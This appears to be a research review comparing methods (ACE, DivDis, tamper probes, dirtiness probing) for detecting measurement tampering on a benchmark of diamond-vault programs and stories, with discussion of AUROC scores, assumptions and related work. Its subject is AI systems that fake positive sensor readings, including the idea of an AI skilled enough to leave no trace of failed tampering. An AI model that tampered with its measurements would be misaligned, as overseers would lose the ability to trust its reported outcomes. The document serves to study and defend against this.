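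A real positive is an example where all measurements are positive and the outcome occurred, while a fake positive is one where all measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur. The benchmark's metric is AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one. An AUROC of 0.985 therefore means the detector ranks 1.5% of such pairs incorrectly.

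Because this score needs no alarm threshold, it doesn't show how many alarms would be correct. Suppose some threshold catches 90% of fake positives and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. With one fake for every four real positives, as in the untrusted diamond programs, 82% of the alarms would be correct. With one fake in every thousand positives, fewer than 2% would be correct.

### ACE, DivDis and the tamper probe

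In 2025 Daniels and colleagues compared ACE (with a bound of 0.1) and DivDis with three methods from the benchmark, using eight random seeds. Two of the three methods were simple baselines, one that learned from the trusted set alone and one that used a network's prediction that all measurements would be positive.

The third was the benchmark's best method, a probe for evidence of tampering. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. This one learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, since a contradiction suggests a failed attempt at tampering. The hope is that it will also recognize successful attempts. About 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted diamond programs have contradictory measurements.

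The probe scored highest on both data sets, with 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within one point of it on the programs and clearly beat both baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but trailed ACE, especially on the stories.

Small differences between these scores may not be meaningful. The same probe scored about 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in initialization and data order caused the change, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

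ACE's result is impressive because its loss did not use the untrusted measurements, which the probe needs. But those measurements may still have influenced ACE's features, because the benchmark's methods start from a network already trained to predict measurements on both the trusted and untrusted sets. The description of the task implies that ACE's heads started from this network too.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could help against an AI skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed tampering attempt. The ACE paper doesn't use the benchmark's other two data sets, on edited texts and on program correctness, which would test this idea better because they contain no strong evidence of failed tampering.

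### Conflict in one direction

Choosing between ACE's heads required no labels, because the two concepts can conflict in only one way in this task. The table shows the untrusted diamond programs used for training.

| Kind of example | Diamond present | All measurements positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Fake positive | No | Yes | 10% |
| Negative | No | No | 50% |
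| Hidden success | Yes | No | Almost none |

Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only one of ACE's two patterns of disagreement, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes":

$$L_T=\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,f_1)+\ell(1\mid x,f_2)\big]$$

This trains head 1 to answer "no" and head 2 to answer "yes" on the selected inputs. If the heads learn the right concepts, head 1 must be the one that follows the diamond. With cows and camels, conflicts occur in both directions, so swapping the heads doesn't change the loss, and someone has to label a few inputs to choose between them.

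The shares also help explain why DivDis trailed ACE. The concepts conflict on 10% of the untrusted programs but would have to conflict on 50% to be independent. On the stories, assuming no hidden successes, the figures are about 15% and 39%. DivDis fell further behind on the stories even though the mismatch is smaller, so the mix rate can't be the whole explanation.

Knowing the direction identifies the more pessimistic head, but that head isn't necessarily right. A head that answers "no diamond" for unusually long programs would have the same role in the loss. The assumption may also fail on the stories, because Roger and colleagues included some in which someone else tries to make the AI appear to have missed its target. If the AI met the target anyway, the conflict would run the other way. The benchmark's score covers only examples where all the measurements are positive, so it can't reveal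 mistakes on these stories if their measurements are negative.

Because of another exclusion, the test doesn't show which concept head 1 learned. Some programs keep the diamond in the vault but also contain tampering that would have made at least one measurement positive even if the diamond had been missing. Roger and colleagues left these programs out because a detector of either missing diamonds or tampering would serve their purpose. Without them, a head that detects whether the measurements are free of tampering could score as well as one that detects whether the diamond is there.

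### Disagreement about harder inputs

The untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones throughout. The trusted programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, while the untrusted ones can also use 76 harder kinds. GPT-4 wrote the trusted stories in simple English and the untrusted ones from a wider range of prompts. The heads could meet their disagreement target by splitting on difficulty, just as heads can by reacting to where an image came from. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest addressing it with the same distance penalty.

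Suppose head 1 matches the measurements, except that it outputs "no diamond" whenever a program contains a hard action. It fits every trusted label. It would also flag every fake positive, because simple actions never produce one, but it would flag many real positives too. If half of the real positives contained a hard action, its AUROC would be 0.75, well below ACE's score. Such a head therefore can't explain ACE's result unless hard actions are rare among real positives.

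Roger and colleagues tested a finer measure of strangeness, called dirtiness probing. It trains a probe only to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. It beat the simple baselines on both data sets, although its training never referred to the diamond or the profit. Some of ACE's success could also come from detecting strangeness. Researchers could check this by testing the heads on strange programs that plainly leave the diamond in place and ordinary-looking ones that remove it.

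### Related work since 2025

No independent replication of either ACE trial appears to have been published by December 2026. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, from 2025, studies a maze where a mouse must find cheese that is usually in one corner. Its method favors training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible, so unlike ACE, it needs the true rewards.

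Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related approach that flags inputs that cause unusual internal activity in a language model. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. This is a reason not to assume ACE's results on two data sets would carry over to others.

The tampering benchmark has had few users. In a review under *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post introducing it, a reader noted only two citations and doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. *RH-Detect* (2026) offers a broader basis for future tests. It combines parts of eleven public data sets on reward hacking into a common format and examines how well trained detectors transfer to sources they were not trained on.
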